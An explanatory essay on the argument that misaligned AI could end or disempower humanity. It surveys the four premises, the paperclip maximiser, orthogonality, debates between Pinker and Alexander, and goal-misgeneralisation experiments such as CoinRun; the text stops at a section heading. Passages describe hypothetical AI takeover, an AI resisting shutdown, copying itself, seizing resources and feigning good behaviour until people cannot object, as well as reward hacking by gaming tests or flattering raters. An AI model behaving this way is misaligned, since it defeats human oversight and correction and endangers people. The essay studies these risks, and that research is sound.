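# The argument that misaligned AI could end humanity, and how researchers have received popular accounts of it

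## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that an AI system that is far more capable than people and pursues goals its makers did not intend could kill everyone or take permanent control of humanity's future. Alan Turing raised a version of this worry on the radio in 1951. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it into a systematic argument in the 2000s and 2010s, and several popular books have since explained it to general readers.

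In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, signed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds a much stronger view. *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the subject, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. Critics think at least one step in the argument fails. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the leading defences of one crucial step fail, and he lists several other points a sceptic might dispute.

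### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part matters because some of the most careful versions of the argument end in disempowerment, where humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. One is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

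The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which is different from making an ordinary error. If a system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, and buys a share that then falls, it has failed in Carlsmith's terms through lack of competence, not because its goals are wrong. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. It also differs from misuse, where a person gets a system to help with something harmful, such as designing a weapon. Misuse can happen even if the system is perfectly aligned with the user's wishes.

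An optimising system searches for and carries out whatever best achieves some goal. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans as soon as a move blocks them. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply feelings or desires. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is useful for reaching another, as money is for most people.

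Carlsmith asks whether a system uses a model of the world to choose actions whose results score well by some criterion. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does, and a thermostat does not. But AlphaGo models only the board, so it cannot plan to protect its power supply. Carlsmith worries about systems that also have what he calls strategic awareness. These systems plan using models of the world good enough to predict, about as reliably as a person could, what would happen if they resisted a shutdown.

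Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and he counts many smaller systems working together. Doubting that any single AI will ever surpass humans at nearly everything is therefore not enough to reject his version of the argument.

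### How developers train a model

A modern AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line.

The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are noise. A training program then feeds the network a passage from a huge collection of text, looks up the word that really came next, and works out a penalty, or loss, from the probability p that the network gave to that word:

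loss = −ln p

If the network gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.5 it falls to about 0.7, and at 1 it would be zero. Calculus shows, for each weight w, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η sets the size of the step. After the program has repeated this over trillions of words, the network predicts text very well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning that no engineer programmed.

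At this point the model continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant, so developers train it further using other measures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and coding, developers often use an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Although the measure changes from stage to stage, training still adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score.

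That is why MIRI describes AI systems as "grown". In a television interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton likened designing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution", in that people understand the procedure well but have a poor understanding of what it produces. The score usually depends on the model's output, and two networks with different inner workings can earn the same score. Developers still have a lot of influence, because they choose the data and the measures, test the result, and retrain when they dislike what they find. Carlsmith makes a related point when he notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, unlike the humans in the popular comparison between humans facing AI and chimpanzees facing humans. The main dispute over the second premise below is how far developers' influence extends to a system's goals.

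### The four premises

The argument from power-seeking, in a condensed form, runs as follows.

1. AI will far exceed human abilities.
2. By default, it will have goals its makers did not intend.
3. Most such goals give it reason to seek power.
4. It could take over before people corrected it.

If all four hold, people build an AI system that is more capable than they are and has goals that differ from what they wanted. Those goals give it reason to gather resources and prevent interference, and it succeeds before anyone can switch it off or retrain it. The result is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control that humanity cannot win back. Humanity then either dies out or survives without a say in its future, and both count as existential catastrophes.

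If any one premise is false, there is a way to avoid catastrophe. If AI never far exceeds human abilities, people can probably outmanoeuvre it. If its goals are the intended ones, its power serves its makers, though who they are remains a large question. If it has no reason to seek power, it resembles other dangerous technology. Carlsmith uses the comparison of a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. And if people can correct a misaligned system in time, the early failures serve as warnings.

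As worded, though, the premises show only that a takeover *could* happen. To conclude that one probably would, the fourth premise has to say "probably would", and the third has to say that the system will act on its reason to seek power, and on a scale that threatens everyone. Thorstad mainly criticizes this stronger version of the third premise. The second premise needs strengthening too. He observes that a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned by the usual definitions, but nobody would worry about it. The argument requires goals so wrong that the system would accept the loss of human control to achieve them.

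Carlsmith's version has six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets them beside a simpler list that, like this report, treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. Carlsmith's third premise combines them. He also includes two steps that the short version leaves unstated. One is that people will have strong incentives to build planning, strategically aware systems. He thinks this is likely but not certain, because many useful tasks may not need such a system. The other is a value judgement, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He objects to humans losing power to systems they no longer control, but he does not assume that humans should always keep power. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would reject even this objection, for example because humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous.

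### The conditional claim and the forecast

The same heading often covers two claims. The conditional claim is that *if* people build superintelligent AI with present methods, catastrophe follows. The forecast is that catastrophe will happen. MIRI makes both. Its conditional claim concerns AI built with roughly the field's current understanding. It also puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, so its forecast is conditional too. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) makes only the conditional claim. He strongly expects superintelligence to be ruthless and badly misaligned without new technical breakthroughs.

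If B stands for people building superintelligence with present methods, and C for the catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe by this route is

P(B) × P(C given B)

Two people might both put the second term at 0.9. If one gives B a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, expecting governments to step in or better methods to arrive first, their forecasts are 81% and 9%. The forecasts differ because the two disagree about politics and the pace of research, though they agree about what misaligned AI would do.

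Carlsmith and MIRI, by contrast, disagree mainly about what would happen once the technology exists. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 65% chance that relevantly powerful systems would become feasible by 2070, and about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Together these imply roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible. He has since raised the 5% figure to above 10%, which is still far below MIRI's. A smaller part of the gap arises because his condition is looser than MIRI's, covering weaker systems and any method of building them.

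### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the system ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

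The story illustrates all four premises, and the system never acts out of hatred for humans. It is better than any person at engineering, planning and persuasion. Its goal is not the one its makers meant to give it. Making as many paperclips as possible takes metal, energy and factories, so controlling these helps. The system would make few or no paperclips if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it to make staples, so it has reason to prevent both. Finally, a system this capable can foresee that people would object, and can behave well until their objections no longer matter.

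Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was using the paperclip example at around the same time, said in 2018 that he had meant a complete failure of alignment, in which the system ends up with a goal that looks random to humans and the best way to satisfy it happens to be making tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. Many readers have understood the story as being about an obedient machine that takes a factory owner's order too literally, but proponents mostly do not mean that. They do not expect actual paperclips either, and MIRI thinks it is hopeless to guess the real goal in advance. It compares the task to predicting, before humans existed, that evolution would produce a species that enjoys slapstick comedy.

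Proponents do mean literally that an AI's indifference would be enough to kill people. MIRI repeats a well-known slogan about AI: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". MIRI also argues that waste heat from rapidly multiplying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI paid no attention to humans.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, found none of this plausible even for a clip-making robot in a garage, let alone for anything that deserved to be called superintelligent. He asked why such a mind would keep one fixed goal when people revise theirs as circumstances change. Bostrom's reply, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that a system could have any amount of this skill while pursuing a goal that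 people find pointless. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. It answers the charge that a paperclip maximiser is a contradiction in terms, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build one, since, as Bostrom says, it concerns which minds are possible and not which are easy to make.

### Where the argument came from

Samuel Butler was urging war on the machines in 1863, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Turing's remarks of 1951 are closer to the modern argument. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May, he said that even if people could control thinking machines by cutting the power at the right moments, the species would "feel greatly humbled". He was half joking, and added that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. He was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written for a radio discussion programme,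 where he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing's remarks contain the first premise and something like the fourth, with nothing in between about the machines' goals.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism for the first premise. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought that one was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his reasoning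 about what would follow from such a machine does not depend on the date. By 1970 he was more uneasy about control. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he explained that an off switch might not help because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the third premise its modern form in a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources, because it can't play chess when it is off and can play more with more resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper credits Omohundro and restates the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, but objects to his word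 "drives" because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so.

The second premise has changed the most since then. In Bostrom's 2003 story, programmers cause the trouble by specifying the wrong goal, which assumes that they could have put in the right one if they had thought harder. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to train a system to have a chosen goal.

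## Whether AI will far exceed human abilities

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that some AI safety circles accept on faith the argument's first premise, that AI will far exceed human abilities. He compares them to a scientist who assumes that people will soon bring dinosaurs back to life, and whose colleagues would interrupt to ask why. Proponents do give reasons for the premise, and their claims about what is physically possible are much harder to dispute than their extrapolations from recent progress.

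### Why people may not be the ceiling

Human brains are physical objects that think. If thinking is a kind of computation, a machine could in principle do it too, and it could also run faster than a brain and be copied. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagined an artificial Einstein that thinks just as the real one did, only a thousand times faster. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and the artificial one would take under four days. Aaronson then added thousands of copies, along with sped-up versions of other geniuses, all able to talk to one another and none of them growing old. He used the example to show that something plainly superhuman is possible if the mind is a computation. He did not expect anyone to build AI by simulating past geniuses, and whether people can build a superhuman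 machine remains a question for engineers.

Computers also have better memories. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist on the other side of that debate, agrees that since the 1970s a few lines of code have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any human. He thinks this shows that such feats have little to do with curing cancer.

In a second round a month later, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson asked why anyone should think the brain is close to the physical limit. The brain had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry around and run on very little energy, and our ancestors had no use for algebraic number theory. A data centre has none of these constraints. This doesn't show how to build a better mind or how long it would take, but it would be an odd coincidence if the physical limit were right at the human level.

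At some tasks, machines have also surpassed people soon after coming close to their level. AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players in March 2016 and won all three games against the top-ranked player the following year. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Williams also thinks that a scenario the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about AI up to 2026, has held up well. Two examples are too few to judge anyone's overall forecasting record, but in both of them the people who expected fast progress did better.

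### The intelligence explosion and the speed of takeoff

Good's argument of 1965 was that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still. That gives a feedback loop, but a feedback loop does not have to explode. A simple model shows what it depends on. Let A stand for how capable AI is at AI research, and suppose that AI does all of this research itself:

dA/dt = c × A^k

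The left side is the rate at which A improves, c is a constant, and k measures how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first then takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Real machines would reach some physical limit before then, though possibly one far above the human level. If k is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress continues without an explosion.

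Nobody knows the value of k, or whether it stays the same as AI improves. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes a related point in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but they understood nuclear reactions well enough to work out that it wouldn't. There is no comparable theory of how a machine would use its intelligence to become more intelligent.

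Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff takes days or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. The speed matters mostly because it determines how long people would have to notice and correct a problem. Williams describes a cluster of views, common among people who work on AI safety, in which AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will follow quickly, and the world may then go through a century of technological progress in a decade. The premise that AI will eventually far exceed human abilities doesn't depend on these dates or on the speed of takeoff.

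### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after the Olympiad gold, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Independent checks have confirmed it, and Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

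Progress on software is easier to measure. Williams cites METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human and finds the longest ones that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For certain software tasks, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. The length grows about threefold in a year at the earlier pace and eight to sixteenfold at the recent one. However, a 50% success rate is a low standard for many jobs, and software tasks may not be typical of other work.

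The important evidence for an intelligence explosion is about AI research. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments, even if it seldom comes up with the key idea. But Good's loop requires machines that can do all of the research, and nobody knows when those will arrive. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

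### Pinker's objection

Pinker thinks that talk of superintelligence starts from a mistake about what intelligence is. In a passage that Alexander quotes from Pinker's open letter of September 2026, Pinker says that people who fear an AI catastrophe treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that they can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He replies that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

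Pinker gave the reasoning at more length in 2022, in the debate on Aaronson's blog. He defines intelligence there as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or to throw the game, and may depend on whether it plays under professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring "just better and better gadgets", since a company that wants a good driverless car has no reason to care whether it could also babysit.

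Pinker also doubts that faster thinking would help much. He says Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, and that his call for a world government to prevent humanity's self-destruction would have been no wiser if he had produced it in seconds. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would barely help without some way of knowing where to look. Scientists learn where to look partly from experiments, and faster thinking would not shorten clinical trials or particle accelerator runs, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

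Aaronson answered that Pinker had switched examples on him. The artificial Einstein was by assumption already as good as the real one at finding the promising theories, and only then did Aaronson speed it up. This seems right as far as theorising goes, but it leaves the accelerators and the clinical trials. The effect is easy to calculate. If a share s of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else n times faster, then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

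1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If half of research time is spent waiting, making the rest a thousand times faster only doubles the speed of research. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, research speeds up about tenfold. Pinker's point therefore rules out a thousandfold acceleration in any science with much waiting in it, but not the tenfold acceleration Williams describes, a century of progress in a decade.

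Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern in a statistical factor called g. Pinker has long defended g, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked why it could not extend beyond the human range. In the July 2022 sequel, he replied that g describes differences among humans and is irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a "supervehicle" is no way to design one. In his view, superintelligence is like Superman's powers, which people could recognise but will never encounter.

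Others have raised similar doubts. Brock (2026) notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks AI makers use the idea of intelligence too narrowly.

### Alexander's reply

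The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had taken part in the 2022 discussions, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considered debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He set out his objections in writing instead.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that his argument needed nothing philosophically dubious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches the human level.

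Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record on AI. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two already on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker replied, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could add two and one, and Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially".

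Alexander's other reply is that abilities are correlated in animals and AI as well as in humans. He cites studies that found something like g in rats, primates and birds, and says that comparisons between species support the common-sense view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. He argues that the same is true of AI. Across generations of models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those skills.

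Pinker would presumably say that this is like the car rating, and he would be right that a correlation does not reveal a mechanism. Successive models differ in size, data and training at the same time, so many of their scores would rise together even if separate mechanisms produced them. But a forecaster may not need to know the mechanism. Horsepower, which Pinker himself called a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how cars move, would have been a good guide to whether cars would become faster than horses.

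### Which of Pinker's points have held up

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. Pinker remarks that 2027, the forecasters' single most likely year when they published, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. His view of intelligence has not changed. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gives him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" but deducts half a point for needing fifty pages.

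Pinker's doubt that larger models would stop making the blunders of earlier ones has not held up. In 2022 Aaronson said that the decade would settle some of these questions, and he proposed watching, among other things, for whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, which they now can. Pinker's prediction of better gadgets has also fared badly, since a single general-purpose model now does work that he expected people to build separate tools for.

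His claim that any system is better at some problems than others still looks right. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he continued to use mostly an older rival. But uneven ability is a problem only for the strongest form of the premise, and no version requires omniscience. Carlsmith's version requires AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, even if it is hopeless at others.

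Pinker's point about experiments has weakened the least. AI's most striking successes have come in areas such as mathematics, where the limit he describes hardly applies. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not require a laboratory, and a computer could check every line of the proof. Success in such areas is weak evidence of how fast AI could advance medicine, where someone still has to run the trials.

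Williams counts Pinker among the "responsible" sceptics and shares much of their doubt, partly because he thinks predictions of the largest and fastest change in history deserve strong suspicion. But he thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, than enthusiasts expect. He knows of no argument that shows AI is heading in a different direction.

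## Whether training gives an AI the goals its makers intend

The argument's second premise is that a very capable AI will, by default, have goals its makers did not intend. The orthogonality thesis, which readers often take to be the reason for believing this, answers only one objection, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be good. Whether real systems end up with bad goals depends on what training produces, and researchers can partly study that by experiment.

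### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and every possible final goal on the other, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

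Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and the weak version holds that nearly any pairing is possible in at least one environment. They reject the strong version. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates why with a thought experiment in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will result in more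 paperclips.

Both versions are about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had established a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument warrants. The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids this mistake in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) by treating the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise, and he is unsure whether that premise is true.

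In 2012, Bostrom made the stronger claim that it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. That was reasonable if programmers were going to write the goal themselves. But today's models learn from human writing, so a pure sand-counter would probably be harder to build than a system that talks about right and wrong much as people do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different objection to the thesis. It calls a complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because intelligence in living things evolved to serve needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but it does not show that other kinds of mind are impossible. Even if every intelligent system must have values of some sort, people might not like those values.

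### The moral-realist objection

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. Häggström points out that this requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but he admits that if they do, most of his defence of orthogonality fails, because he had assumed that a stable goal like making paperclips is possible.

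Bostrom answers that intelligence, in his sense, need not include the ability to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, an AI could be brilliant at planning without understanding morality. Bostrom thereby concedes that a fully rational agent might be good, but his reply is enough for the argument from power-seeking, since the danger comes from the planning.

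Humanity might not be safe even if all three conditions held. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if only pleasure and suffering mattered morally, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to rearrange matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best form. The objection therefore lowers the risk by no more than the probability that all three conditions hold. Someone who puts that probability at 20% should reduce their estimate of the risk by at most a fifth.

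### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept that superintelligence is possible and that the orthogonality thesis is true, at least on a charitable reading of each, but argue that the conclusion does not follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities raised to a superhuman level. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

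Müller and Cannon do not think that keeping to one meaning of "intelligence" helps the argument. Human general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, and people sometimes change their goals as a result. A system with much more general intelligence should be able to do the same, which makes the second premise doubtful. A purely instrumental intelligence, however, might never become dangerous. To threaten anyone, a chess program would have to step back from the game and consider the wider world, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war.

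Müller and Cannon's main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that its insights would stop there.

Häggström replies that AlphaGo+++ could consider such thoughts without accepting them, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, then killing everyone is bad only if it makes the program lose games. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and not care. To judge whether another goal would be better than its own, the program also needs a standard for "better", and its present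 goal is the only one it has. A paperclip maximiser would judge each goal by how many paperclips it leads to, and so would nearly always keep the goal it has.

This works for the kind of system Häggström describes. Müller and Cannon need reflection to lead a machine towards decent goals, and without something like the moral realist's three conditions, nothing guarantees that it would. But Häggström assumes a system with one clear final goal, and training may not produce one. A system with conflicting tendencies might reflect on them and change, as people do. Häggström himself suggests that people are open to new goals partly because they don't know what they want. Such a system would be less like the paperclip maximiser but harder to predict, and there is no particular reason to think it would settle on the goals its makers intended. Müller and Cannon still think a very capable instrumental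 system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Two routes to a wrong goal

To show that an AI would probably have the wrong goals, proponents have to explain how training would produce them. One possibility is that developers measure the wrong thing. If they reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers gets the same reward as a correct one. If they reward answers that people rate highly, a model can score well by flattering the raters or by sounding confident when it is wrong. Scoring well without doing what the measure was meant to capture is called reward hacking. A better measure would fix each of these cases, but nobody has one that captures everything people care about.

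The other possibility, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even if the measure is perfect. Several different goals may earn the same score in the limited range of situations a system encounters during training, so the system may learn one that matches the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this and explains how it differs from reward hacking. A reward hacker gets a high score for doing something its makers did not want, while a system with a misgeneralised goal gets a low score once conditions change because it is competently pursuing a different goal.

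### The CoinRun experiments

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A computer generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one of them. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place.

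The agent still played well. It dodged the enemies, ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to go right. To see why training did not prevent this, let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward of the same size for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level,

R = R′

The training program adjusts the network using only the rewards that occur in training. Given the same starting weights and random choices, it would have produced the same agent if the researchers had rewarded reaching the end instead of getting the coin. The researchers chose the right reward, but nothing in the training distinguished the two goals, so the result depended on which was easier for the network to learn.

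An agent that runs through a level will often bump into the coin by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for the baseline agent. Better skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference. The trained agent also kept running to the right after passing the coin.

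Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable to test whether their agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. Neither had learned about the coin. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference.

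In another experiment the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether the colour or the shape mattered. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

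"Goal" may seem a grand word for this. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The system scores badly in the new conditions, and on average

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

τ is a record of what the system did. The left side is the probability of that record if the system were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and the right side is its probability if the system were pursuing none. They tested this on a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal was being pursued for a system that went to where the target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started from a different square. The calculation becomes impractical in more complicated environments, so in CoinRun the evidence for a goal is the agent's behaviour.

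When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found another fix. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But both fixes depended on someone knowing to vary the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues point out that substitutes like "go right" are common in complicated environments, and that they are often simpler than the real goal or earn reward more often. A developer of a general-purpose assistant has to think of all the substitutes that matter, or vary the training so widely that it separates them from the real goal by luck.

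These agents were small networks whose only input was the screen, and their training included no text about coins or what the researchers wanted. The experiments prove that training with a correct measure does not guarantee the intended goal, but they are a poor guide to how often a large language model will fail this way.

### The analogy with evolution

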